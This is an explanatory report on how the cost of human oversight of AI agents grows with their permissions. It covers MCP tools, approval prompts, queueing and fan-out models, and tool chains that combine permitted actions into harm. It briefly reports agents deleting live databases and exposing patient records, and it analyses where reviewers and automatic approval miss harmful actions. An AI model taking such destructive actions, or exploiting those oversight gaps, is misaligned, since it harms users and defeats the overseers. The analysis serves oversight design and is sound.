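# How the cost of human oversight grows as an AI agent is permitted to do more

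## What an agent is permitted to do, and how people check it

An AI agent is a software system, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other systems as well as by writing text. It may look up records, edit files, send messages or run programs. Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can trick them with instructions hidden in a web page or an email, so people who use agents often keep some way of checking what they do, called human oversight. Oversight takes up a person's time, can keep the agent waiting, and misses some harmful actions. How serious these drawbacks are depends heavily on what the agent is permitted to do.

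### An office assistant gains three tools

If an employee uses a language model to organise her week and it is not connected to any other software, it can only advise her, and she must take every action herself. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes this routine, in which the model proposes steps and the user carries them out one by one, opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email.

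Her employer then connects her calendar to the assistant through a tool, which is a function the model can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. The model produces a short structured request containing the function's name and a date, and the application around the model runs the function and returns the appointments as text. This makes the assistant an agent, though a very limited one. An agent's environment is the system it acts in, in this case one person's calendar, which the tool can read but not change.

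Once the agent also has a tool that sends mail, the employer has to think about permissions. A permission is a setting that allows, forbids or requires approval for a class of actions. A cautious employer might allow every calendar lookup but require approval for every outgoing message. When the model produces a request to send a message, the application holds the request and shows the employee an approval prompt with the recipient and the text. The application sends the message only if she allows it. The new tool also expands the agent's environment, since mail can reach anyone with an address.

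Last, the employer adds a shell, the text interface through which programmers operate a computer. The calendar tool takes a date and returns appointments, but the shell is a general-purpose tool that accepts any command, including one that lists the files in a folder or one that deletes them. The result depends on the command, the account that runs it and the networks the machine can reach. At the approval prompt, the employee now has to judge a line of code instead of a letter and a name.

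### The Model Context Protocol

Until recently, a developer who wanted to connect a model to a calendar or a mailbox had to write code for that one connection. In 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented a common standard, MCP, to replace these separate integrations, and it has since become the usual way to connect tools to agents. In July 2026, the MCP project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports a fourfold rise within the year.

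*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) explains the arrangement with the example of booking a flight. The traveller talks to a host, the application that contains the model and enforces permissions. Inside the host, a client passes messages to a server, a program that offers the booking system's tools. There are separate tools for searching for flights, picking a seat, making the reservation and taking payment. The client retrieves a list of these tools from the server, and the model then calls them as the task requires. An office assistant works the same way, with one server for the calendar and another for mail.

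The standard also changes who decides what an agent can reach. An engineer used to read both systems' documentation and build the connector, with safeguards. Now an employee can install a server herself and, as Errico and colleagues point out, give an agent broad access to sensitive systems without understanding what that entails. Errico and both colleagues work for security vendors and have a commercial interest in the problem, but the point about who connects the systems doesn't depend on that.

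The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts. It uses the word "SHOULD" for these recommendations, whereas technical standards use "MUST" for requirements. Each application's developer therefore decides how often to ask for confirmation.

Tools can carry labels that help with that decision. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) describe four: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with an open-ended set of outside parties. An application might skip the prompt for a read-only tool from a trusted server and ask before running a destructive one. If a label is missing, the specification defaults to the riskier value. The maintainers acknowledge that labels enforce nothing, since a server's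 developer can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. For a guarantee, they point to network controls or a sandbox, which enforces a boundary around what a program can reach.

Labels work much better for narrow tools than for a shell. A tool's label is the same for every call, so an accurate label for a shell has to allow for the most destructive command anyone could run. An application that follows the label will then show the same warning for listing a folder as for erasing it. A server that knows what a particular call would do can warn more selectively. The July 2026 version of the protocol makes it easier for a server to ask the user a question during a call, and the database company Supabase wants to use this to ask for confirmation before a query deletes data or a new project incurs a charge.

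### Action space, autonomy and goal complexity

People often mean different things when they call an agent "more powerful". *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes three properties. An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take in the world. Its autonomy is its ability to complete tasks without outside direction or controls, such as follow-up instructions from a person. Its goal complexity is its ability to pursue a high-level objective by breaking it into parts and adapting its plan over a long period.

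The office assistant shows how autonomy, goal complexity and action space can each change while the others stay the same. If the employer switches off the approval prompt for mail, the assistant's autonomy goes up but its action space doesn't change, because it could already send mail with the employee's consent. If the employer instead swaps in a better model with a longer memory, and the assistant can now organise a three-day conference where it used to manage single meetings, its goal complexity goes up. Adding the shell enlarges the action space, even if the model is the same and the employee still approves every command. The three are harder to separate in practice, because a better model will also find more to do with the same shell.

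Stein writes that tools define the action space, but permissions and environments also help define it. A mail tool that can reach only colleagues allows fewer actions than one that can reach any address, and a shell on an empty test machine allows far fewer than a shell on a laptop full of saved passwords. Permissions also matter in Stein's own example, where ChatGPT can reach a Google Drive folder through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser if the user supplies a login, or through code execution if the user supplies access tokens.

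Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and at the University of Oxford, and he set out to measure how the action space of agents in general is changing. He describes tools by five attributes:

- direct impact: a perception tool reads data, a reasoning tool analyses it, and an action tool changes something outside the agent;
- generality: a narrow tool works in a constrained environment, such as one company's booking system, and a general-purpose tool opens an unconstrained one, such as the web;
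- task domain, including how much is at stake in that kind of work;
- geography, meaning where people use the tool;
- AI co-authorship, meaning whether a coding agent helped to write it.

Geography and co-authorship don't affect what one office assistant can do. Stein includes them because he is also interested in the combined reach of all agents and whether agents will eventually build tools faster than people can track them.

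Stein gathered 73,338 candidate public MCP servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of servers, and filtered them down to 19,388 working servers with 177,436 tools. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools by attribute. Fourteen experts each checked a hundred of its labels for direct impact and agreed with 81% of them. For generality, six experts agreed with 72%, so the figures on general-purpose tools are less reliable. To judge the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations and used a US survey in which workers rate the consequences of their own decisions.

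The number of public tools grew 36-fold, from about 4,888 in January 2025 to about 177,000 in February 2026. Over the sixteen months from November 2024, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, and from 21% to 71% among servers published by registered companies. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, mostly because of tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Most action tools serve occupations with medium stakes, such as systems administration. Finance is the exception, and the number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

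A download records that someone installed a server, which the agent may never have used. Reinstalling the server on a fresh virtual machine adds another download, while a connector already built into a chatbot adds none, however many people rely on it. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download data, and he credits each installation equally to every tool on the server. The rise from 27% to 65% is therefore decent evidence of what developers are equipping agents to do, but weak evidence of what the agents then did. No agent has more than a small fraction of the 177,000 tools, and that total could double without any one assistant gaining a new power.

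### Three ways to measure how much an agent can do

Even for a single agent, the number of tools is a poor measure of what it is permitted to do. In Stein's data, general-purpose tools make up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads, so a count gives too little weight to the tools that let an agent do the most.

Three versions of the office assistant illustrate the difficulty. The first has fifty read-only tools, each returning records from a different company system. The second has the calendar and mail tools. The third has a single shell that runs under the employee's account on a machine with an internet connection.

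| Measure | Fifty read-only tools | Calendar and mail | One shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tools | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| Reachable effects | Shows company records to the employee; changes nothing | Shows appointments; sends any message to any address | Anything the employee's account can do, including editing and deleting files, installing programs and contacting outside computers |
| Worst irreversible effect | The employee reads a record she had no right to see | Confidential information goes to an outsider | Permanent loss of files that have no backup, or disclosure of company data in bulk |

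Ranking the three by number of tools puts them in exactly the wrong order. An agent with the shell can also do everything the fifty tools do if the employee's account can open the same fifty systems.

Ranking permissions by the effects they let an agent reach gives the right order, and a reviewer has to be ready to judge those effects. But nobody can list every effect an agent can have through a shell. Stein's method can track how common general-purpose tools are, but he acknowledges that it cannot meaningfully classify what agents do with them. He notes that a tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, whereas a browser can fetch a necessary file or a piece of malware. If general-purpose tools keep spreading, he expects reviewing individual calls to become arduous for users. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, settings can permit or block a narrow tool outright, while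 potentially risky general-purpose tools need a user's review.

The worst irreversible effect an agent could have is easier to establish, because an employer can usually identify it without listing every possible command. Stein reports that agents in real use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and he traces these incidents to tools capable of irreversible actions. But this measure doesn't show how often an agent will come near the worst case. An assistant that sends one message a month has the same entry in the table as one that sends a thousand a day, although the second makes far more work for whoever approves the messages.

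Of the two better measures, reachable effects determine the variety of actions a person may have to understand, and the worst irreversible effect determines how much harm a single miss can do. Both depend on the environment. The same shell, confined to a copy of one folder with no network connection, can ruin the copy and little else. Both also depend on the agent's other permissions, because permitted actions can together do harm that none of them does alone. Security engineers have long dealt with excess permissions by applying the principle of least privilege, which is to grant only the permissions the task needs.

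### What overseers do

The current version of Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand the systems' limits, monitor them, stay alert to the temptation to over-rely on them, override or reverse their output, and stop them. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

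Much less is recorded about how people oversee agents day to day. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, all regular users of coding agents, in July and August 2025. They found four kinds of oversight work: control in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and later review. These categories partly reflect the interviewers' questions about what people did before, during and after an agent's run. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. The study is still useful because it shows that oversight involves more than watching a screen.

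Control in advance means setting limits before handing over a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others maintained a file of standing instructions about the project, and some kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over the agent, whatever they configured. In the office, the employer sets a limit of this kind by deciding that outgoing mail needs approval.

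In joint planning, the developer and the agent settle on an approach before the agent starts. The developers went back and forth over a written plan, cut large tasks into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to show what they wanted. They did this so they would have less to review and repair afterwards. They found it hard to know how much to spell out, because the agents missed things any colleague would have taken for granted, but at some point explaining a task takes more work than doing it.

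Live monitoring was rare. Most of the developers never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked at the logs mostly skimmed them. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a run that took too long. Stepping in was also awkward. One developer found that a straying agent did not return to the task when corrected, so the developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people skipped live monitoring because they had already divided the work into such small tasks. If so, the habit may not carry over to agents that work for hours. An approval prompt also requires a person's attention during a run, but the agent stops and waits, so nobody has to watch it between prompts.

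Later review, the inspection and correction of finished work, came up more often than anything else. Its thoroughness depended on what the code was for. One developer, whose work fed into a larger system, read and approved every line, while another, who was building a prototype for a demonstration, was content to let the agent "run wild". Reviewing code written by someone else is slow, and each correction requires another review because the agent may have changed other parts of the code while making it. As a shortcut, many developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and some checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.

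These were experienced programmers in well-funded companies, and they had an advantage that an office worker may lack, because code usually stays in draft until somebody accepts it. A reviewer who finds a fault days later can still keep it out of the product. An employee who finds a mistake in a sent email can apologise, but she can no longer stop the message. Actions like this have to be checked beforehand, either by a permission that forbids them or by an approval prompt that holds them until she has looked.

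## What oversight costs, and how each part of the cost grows

When the office assistant holds an email for approval, the employee spends a few seconds reading it, and the assistant stops work on that task until she answers. If she approves an email she should have stopped, the company also bears any resulting damage. Someone also had to decide beforehand that emails need approval and calendar lookups don't. Time, delay and damage are measured in different units, but an employer who wants to compare two sets of permissions has to find a way to add them up.

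### The cost as a sum

For one agent over one day, the cost of oversight is roughly

cost = S + (c × N × t) + (k × N × w) + (A × p × m × L)

- S is the day's share of the cost of setting up permissions, which covers choosing the tools, deciding what needs approval and revising those decisions.
- N × t is the review burden, the number of decisions a person has to make multiplied by the time each one takes. The value of an hour of that person's time is c.
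- N × w is the agent's waiting time. The average time from a request to its answer is w, and k is what an hour of delay costs.
- A × p × m × L is the expected missed harm. The agent takes A actions, each with probability p of being harmful. The chance that nobody stops a harmful action is m, and L is its severity, the average loss when it runs.

A harmful action can run because it never reached a reviewer or because the reviewer approved it. The share of harmful actions that run, m, includes both cases and equals 1 − (q × d). In this formula, q is the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer, and d is the detection rate, the share of those that the reviewer stops. If the settings send 90% of harmful actions to a reviewer who stops half of them, she stops 45% of the total and 55% run. Even a perfect reviewer could not stop the 10% that never reach her.

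Setting up an agent's permissions takes repeated work, even though one decision may cover thousands of later actions. For *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's product blog, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed a platform manager at Garner Health. He described a tedious cycle of adding commands to an approved list by hand, then seeing the software reject commands that chained several programs together.

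The time per review depends on how much the reviewer has to know. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an approver has to judge each step as an expert in the task would, foresee side effects, and keep track of the agent's plan and earlier actions, often from several places on the screen. This takes much longer for a command that changes a database than for a meeting invitation. Their position paper contains no timings, but it explains why t can't be a constant.

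The sum leaves some things out. When a reviewer refuses a legitimate action, someone has to find out what happened and start the task again. Later review of finished work belongs in N × t, even though it happens without a prompt. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents wears down the skills a reviewer needs, so d may fall over time.

### Two hundred prompts a day

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports how long people took to decide on agents' requests. The median was 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt and 38.6 seconds with a full log of the agent's earlier actions. The log also led to fewer harmful approvals. If the assistant with the shell produces 200 approval prompts a day, answering them at those median times would take about 54 minutes with conventional prompts and about 2 hours 9 minutes with full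 logs, which is more than a quarter of an eight-hour day.

Both totals are probably too low for decisions made at that pace. A total depends on the mean time per decision, and a few requests that take several minutes pull the mean above the median. The volunteers also made only 12 decisions each in a sitting of about 20 minutes, whereas an employee would answer 200 prompts a day between other tasks and lose time finding her place after each one. With that many prompts, though, she will probably start answering faster, and her detection rate may fall as she does.

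### What raises each term

Adding a tool, loosening a permission and opening a larger environment all widen what the agent can do, but they affect the sum differently.

| Change | Setting up | Review time | Waiting | Expected missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new tool, with approval for every call | Rises | Rises with every call | Rises | Rises by the harm the reviewer fails to stop |
| A new tool, with every call allowed automatically | Rises | Stays the same | Stays the same | Rises by the full expected harm of the new calls |
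| Automatic approval for a tool that used to need a person | Rises slightly | Falls | Falls | Rises by the harm the reviewer used to stop |
| A larger environment for the same tools | Rises if anybody revises the settings | Rises if requests become harder to judge | Rises with review time | Rises, often through severity |

A new tool can also reduce the work of oversight. If the assistant gets a narrow tool for searching a folder, the employee no longer has to read the shell commands it used to run for those searches, and the employer can safely stop asking her about them.

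A larger environment is easy to overlook because the list of tools and the settings may not change. Suppose an assistant could send mail only to colleagues and can now write to any address. It may send as many messages as before, but the employee now has to check whether each recipient should have the information, which raises t. L also rises, because a mistake that used to embarrass a colleague could now disclose a contract to a competitor.

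The value of p for mail also depends on the agent's other permissions. If the assistant can read confidential files, an ordinary email is more likely to contain something it shouldn't, so an employer who estimates each tool's risk separately will get p wrong.

### Asking a person, or letting the action run

For each new class of action, an employer can require approval or let the agent go ahead without it. Requiring approval adds review time and waiting. Skipping approval adds neither, and reduces review time if the action previously needed approval, but it leaves nobody to stop harmful actions.

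A prompt is worth its cost if the review prevents a larger loss on average. Suppose, using invented figures, that an hour of the employee's time is worth $60 and a review takes 30 seconds, so each review costs 50 cents. One action in 10,000 is harmful, and she stops half of the harmful ones. If the average harmful action does L dollars of damage, a review prevents an average loss of 0.5 × 1/10,000 × L. Ignoring the cost of waiting, this exceeds 50 cents when L is more than $10,000. Most calendar lookups could do only a small fraction of that damage, while a command that can erase the only copy of a customer database may easily do more.

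Now the employer lets 180 of the 200 daily actions run automatically. This cuts prompts by 90% and saves the employee 90 minutes, or $90, a day. If a harmful action does $5,000 of damage, the expected missed harm on those 180 actions rises from $45 to $90 a day, so the total cost of oversight falls by $45. If it does $20,000 of damage, missed harm rises from $180 to $360 and the total cost rises by $90, though the employee sees the same prompts in both cases.

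The employer would also take a long time to find out. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the 180 automatic actions a day include a harmful one about every 56 working days. For weeks, the only visible effect is the time saved. A drop in prompts therefore doesn't prove that oversight costs less. The cost may only have moved from prompts, which people notice every few minutes, to harmful actions, which they notice a few times a year.

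Review time also tends to fall by less than the number of prompts, because the easy requests are the first to be approved automatically. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the autonomous-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck about a prototype he built in which a small model approved about 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. At that rate, a person would review 20 of the 200 prompts. If the original 200 took 16.3 seconds each and the remaining 20 need 38.6, review time falls by 76%, from 54 minutes to 13, while the number of prompts falls by 90%.

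Automatic approval may still be worthwhile. If something else stops harmful actions as well as the person did, m need not rise. Anthropic makes that claim for the classifier in its auto mode, a model that checks a coding agent's actions in place of most approval prompts. The evidence for the claim has to come from the harmful actions the classifier stops and misses, because the number of prompts measures neither.

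### Waiting grows faster than the number of requests

An agent's wait includes the time its request spends behind other requests. The simplest mathematical model of a queue has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and a mean time from arrival to answer of

w = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of requests the reviewer could handle in an hour if she never ran out of them. At 30 seconds per request, the service rate is 120 requests an hour.

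| Requests per hour | Share of her time the reviewer is busy | Mean time from request to answer | Average number of requests pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute | 1 |
| 108 | 90% | 5 minutes | 9 |
| 114 | 95% | 10 minutes | 19 |

When requests rise from 60 to 114 an hour, the reviewer's work rises by 90%, but each agent's wait rises tenfold. Near the limit of 120, even the small increase from 108 to 114 doubles the wait. This happens because random arrivals come in bunches. A reviewer who is busy half the time clears a bunch quickly in the quiet minutes that follow, but one who is busy 95% of the time has so few quiet minutes that the next bunch arrives before she has dealt with the last. At 120 requests an hour or more, the backlog grows for as long as the requests keep coming.

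The last column is the arrival rate multiplied by the wait, which also gives the agents' combined waiting time. At 114 requests an hour, agents lose 19 hours of running time in every hour the reviewer works. How much that matters depends on k, which is small if nobody needs the result before tomorrow and large if an agent has stopped halfway through repairing a website that customers are trying to use.

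Slower, more careful review also lengthens the queue. At 16.3 seconds per request, a reviewer can handle about 221 requests an hour, and at 38.6 seconds, about 93. If 80 requests arrive each hour, the mean wait rises from about 26 seconds to about four and a half minutes, so making each review 2.4 times as long makes the wait more than ten times as long. An employer who widens an agent's permissions and requires approval can end up with both more requests and requests that are harder to judge.

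The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Requests arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate.
- Review times vary widely around their average, in the pattern statisticians call exponential.
- One reviewer takes the requests in order and never leaves her desk.
- The day is long enough for the queue to settle into its average behaviour.
- A long queue does not slow the arrival of new requests.

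Real review times may vary less than this, which would shorten the queue. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the mean wait at 108 requests an hour would be 2.75 minutes instead of 5. The wait grows when requests arrive in bunches, such as when a dozen agents start work at nine o'clock. The agent also waits when the reviewer is away from her desk. If she takes two minutes on average to notice and answer each of 200 prompts a day, the agent loses 6 hours 40 minutes, even with no queue.

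The assumption about new requests fits a company security desk that serves hundreds of agents. It doesn't fit one person with five agents, because an agent waiting for an answer usually sends no further requests. When that holds, the queue can't be longer than five requests, and the cost is instead that some agents add nothing to the work done.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers met this problem two decades ago with robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can carry on usefully without attention. The robot's attention demand is the share of the person's time it takes up, so

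attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once, is 1 divided by the attention demand, which is the share of the person's attention that each robot takes up. An agent that works for two minutes and then needs a 30-second review takes up 20% of a person's attention, which gives a fan-out of 5. While the person reviews one agent's request, the other four keep working.

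In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood used the relation to measure interfaces, since an observer can time how long a robot stays active and count how many robots a person keeps active. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) used the related idea of neglect tolerance to estimate the largest robot team a person can manage and to predict how a given team will perform. Those predictions require the robots to be independent of one another in certain ways, and coding agents that edit the same files are not.

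Measured fan-out is often small. For an urban search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan its own actions and 1.66 for one that couldn't. By the formula, the planning robot took up about 43% of the operator's attention and the other about 60%. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a higher limit in Olsen and Wood's tests with simulated robots, where returns diminished after about eight robots. Olsen and Wood thought the limit depended heavily on the task, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* indicates that returns don't level off in some tasks.

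Fan-out is an upper limit that a person can reach only if the agents take turns perfectly. In practice, two agents sometimes stop at the same moment and one has to wait. The standard queueing model for a fixed group, developed for factory machines that share a repairer, estimates the loss. If agents work for an average of two minutes between reviews and each review takes an average of 30 seconds, with both times varying at random, five agents wait an average of 67 seconds for an answer and about 3.2 of them are working at any time. With ten agents, the wait is about three minutes and 4.0 are working. Doubling the number of agents therefore yields only about a quarter more work. An eleventh agent would add almost nothing, because the person is already busy more than 99% of the time.

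Neglect time also means something different for software agents. A neglected robot usually stops or wanders off course, so the time until its performance drops is a fair guide to when it needs help. An agent that needs approval stops because of a setting, which the employer can change. Vorwerck reports that coding agents in auto mode work nine times as long between interruptions as they did under the previous default. If the neglect time of the agent in the example rose by the same factor, from two minutes to 18, its fan-out would rise from 5 to 37, and the person could answer the prompts of 37 agents. The formula doesn't account for whether she would know what they were doing.

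### People who run agents in parallel

Zhou, who uses auto mode for all his coding, usually has three or four sessions open and checks them when he needs to. That is far below 37. Fan-out counts only the time spent answering requests, and Zhou also has to give each session its task, follow its progress and judge the result. One evening he started an agent at ten o'clock. It ran until five in the morning with no prompts and left three sets of proposed code changes for him to review when he got up. He still approves some actions by hand, including the comments an agent writes on a colleague's code. These accounts come from satisfied customers on a vendor's blog, so they are better evidence of how people arrange their work than of how well it goes.

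The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026, the agents that employees directed in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour employees worked. They conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. In *The Agent Workforce Kit*, Dominguez (2026) puts the ratio at 19 to 1 in the company's research organisations.

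*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person. This figure includes waiting for instructions as well as for approvals, and it doesn't show whether a person had too many agents or had just left a session open. In the shared-repairer model, 20 agents with two minutes of work per 30-second review would wait about 80% of the time, but so would a single agent that finished a quick task while its user was away. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) also points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Without that information, nobody can put a value on k, and 80% idle time may be anything from a serious loss to none.

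Anthropic's researchers also tracked the work of managing agents, which they call meta-work. It includes writing specifications for multi-agent runs, setting agents to review one another and building monitors. According to Dominguez, meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Hochstein puts the share at 29% for infrastructure, the highest of any group.

The 22% is a share of sessions, not staff time. Some sessions last minutes and others hours, and employees also work outside them. It also doesn't measure all oversight, since an engineer who carefully checks an agent's code during an ordinary programming session is not necessarily doing meta-work. Much of the increase belongs under S, because someone who builds a monitor or writes instructions for agents is spending time now so that people will have fewer decisions to make later. Dominguez reports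 that the number of written standing instructions for agents at the company grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year, and somebody has to keep those up to date.

Employees also found that the agents were bad at signalling urgency. One engineer quoted by Hochstein compared them to children who call with the same alarm whether they want a juice box opened or have cut a finger. A reviewer who takes such requests in the order they arrive will sometimes leave an urgent one waiting. Staff at Anthropic have tried using an agent to sort other agents' requests, which helps only if it can tell which ones are urgent.

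Reading the agents' output is another part of the cost. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long an employee would need to read everything her agents write in a week. Hochstein gives the assumptions as 0.75 words per token (the unit of text a model produces) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours, legal and policy staff 26, and finance and accounting staff 43. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, more than the 168 in a week. At that reading speed, 424 hours corresponds to more than six million words.

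Nobody needs to read all of it. An agent may write the same file several times, and only the last version counts. Reading speed is also a poor guide to review time, because checking a page of code takes much longer than reading it. But the engineers are plainly approving work they have mostly not read, which may cause them to miss more harm. Dominguez reports that engineers removed or reverted agent-written code about as often as code they had written by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. That suggests the agents' ordinary mistakes are no more common than people's. It is much weaker evidence about rare and serious harm, because engineers revert code only after somebody has noticed what is wrong with it.

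## Harm that appears only when permitted actions are combined

An employer who approves an AI office assistant's tools one at a time can judge each of them sensibly and still end up with a dangerous agent. A tool that reads the salary file does no harm if the assistant can show the result only to the payroll manager, and a tool that sends email does little harm if the assistant has no access to anything confidential. But an assistant with both tools can email everyone's salary to a stranger, even when each tool works as intended.

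### The argument from combinations

This possibility is the basis of an argument that the cost of oversight grows faster than the number of tools. It has three premises:

- Harm can lie in a sequence of actions even if every action in it is permitted.
- The number of possible sequences multiplies as an agent gets more tools.
- A reviewer who wants to prevent such harm therefore has to consider sequences, and not only single actions.

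An agent with n tools has n × (n − 1) ordered pairs of different tools. Order matters because an agent can leak a file by reading it and then sending mail, but not by sending the mail first. Going from 10 tools to 90, a ninefold increase, multiplies the number of ordered pairs by 89, from 90 to 8,010. Ordered triples go from 720 to 704,880. Agents also call the same tool repeatedly, so even ten tools allow a trillion possible sequences of 12 calls.

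If reviewers had to consider sequences of actions, setting up permissions and answering approval prompts would both take longer. Each new tool would need checking against all the existing ones. An employer could review 90 tools in an hour and a half at one minute per tool, but reviewing every ordered pair of those tools at the same rate would take more than three working weeks. The person answering an approval prompt would also have to think about what the agent had done before.

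### Chains of tools in public servers

There is good evidence for the first premise. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,121 public MCP servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, a language model judged whether the first could produce something the second would use, such as a file or a saved setting. The researchers then used fixed rules to keep only chains of up to four tools that began with untrusted input and ended in an operation that could do damage. A model then drafted a test to demonstrate each suspected flaw.

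The analysis produced 27,123 reports of flaws, 8,422 of which (31%) involved a chain of tools. In some chains, one tool checks its input for dangerous requests, but a second tool on the same server can change what a harmless-looking request will do. In others, ordinary browsing and upload tools can together send a private file to an outsider's website. The maintainers of one widely used browser server first told the researchers that a flaw of this kind was outside their security policy, but fixed it about two weeks later.

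To find out how many reports were correct, the researchers ran the tests for 100 sampled servers on isolated machines. They confirmed 105 of 130 reports about single tools and 19 of 20 about chains. They also ran the last tool in each of the 19 confirmed chains by itself, and it never produced the harmful effect, which is strong evidence that the combination was responsible.

However, a sample of 20 is small, and the 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers. The 31% is also a share of reports, so it doesn't measure how many servers or tools have a flaw. Servers with 50 or more tools account for 31% of all chain reports but for none of the 20 that the researchers tested.

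Combinations may matter more in whole agents than in single servers. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by Wu and colleagues of 20 open-source agent applications, in which 302 of 365 confirmed flaws needed more than one tool. Those applications had about 50 tools each, while the servers in Zha's collection averaged nine. This is consistent with combinations mattering more as the number of tools grows, but the comparison is weak evidence because the two teams used different methods and looked for different flaws.

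Zha and colleagues also left out chains that run across servers. Suppose an agent gets its 90 tools from ten servers with nine tools each. Of the 8,010 ordered pairs of tools, 720 are within a single server and the other 91% cross between servers. Server developers can't check those pairs because they don't know what else a user will install. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, found a similar gap in five protocols for connecting agents. They identified 30 failures that appeared only when protocols or servers worked together. None of the five protocols made anyone responsible for preventing such failures, so the job falls to whoever puts the agent together.

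### A theorem about permissions that leak

An employer may not be able to rely on software to determine whether a set of permissions allows some sequence of actions that leads to trouble. Computer scientists studied a version of this problem when many users had begun to share one machine, and *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no program can solve it for every system.

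"Protection in Operating Systems" (1976) describes a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, and a list of rights in each cell, such as the right to read. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes users and files. For example, one command might let a file's owner give a colleague the right to read it. Users may issue the commands in any order. A right leaks if some sequence of commands adds it to a cell that lacked it, and a system is safe for that right if no sequence can leak it.

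The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Harrison and colleagues showed how to design a permission system that imitates any such machine. Each square of the tape becomes a row in the table, the symbol on it becomes a right, and each step of the machine becomes a command. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. A program that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any computation will reach its final state. Mathematicians had already proved that problem undecidable, meaning that no program can solve it in every case, so predicting leaks is undecidable too.

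The problem becomes decidable under certain restrictions, though some of them are severe:

- If every command makes only one change to the table, a program can always find the answer. But even creating a file and recording who owns it takes two changes, so this rules out ordinary operating systems.
- If no command can create users or files, the table has a limited number of possible states and a program can in principle search them all. The search may still take far too long, because the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the table.
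- For one specific system, which Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*.

The problem stays undecidable even when removing rights is forbidden, as Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, one in the proof for single-change commands. They repaired that proof, and the main theorem was unaffected. They also showed that the theorem holds for definitions of safety closer to the word's ordinary meaning.

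The theorem rules out any method that works for all systems, but someone may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result should not discourage people who verify operating systems, who would have to work on restricted cases. The theorem also does not establish how fast the cost of review grows.

For agents, much depends on whether permissions can change during a run. If the office assistant has a calendar tool and a mail tool, and neither can alter any settings, it can't gain new rights and the 1976 problem doesn't arise. The salary leak is still possible, because it needs no new rights. A shell that can create accounts and change file permissions is much closer to the general case.

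*SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, similarly proves that no program can examine an arbitrary language-model agent and determine whether it will ever attempt an action outside a fixed set of permissions. An employer can instead block each forbidden action when the agent attempts it, which requires no prediction. But this does not prevent harm caused entirely by permitted actions.

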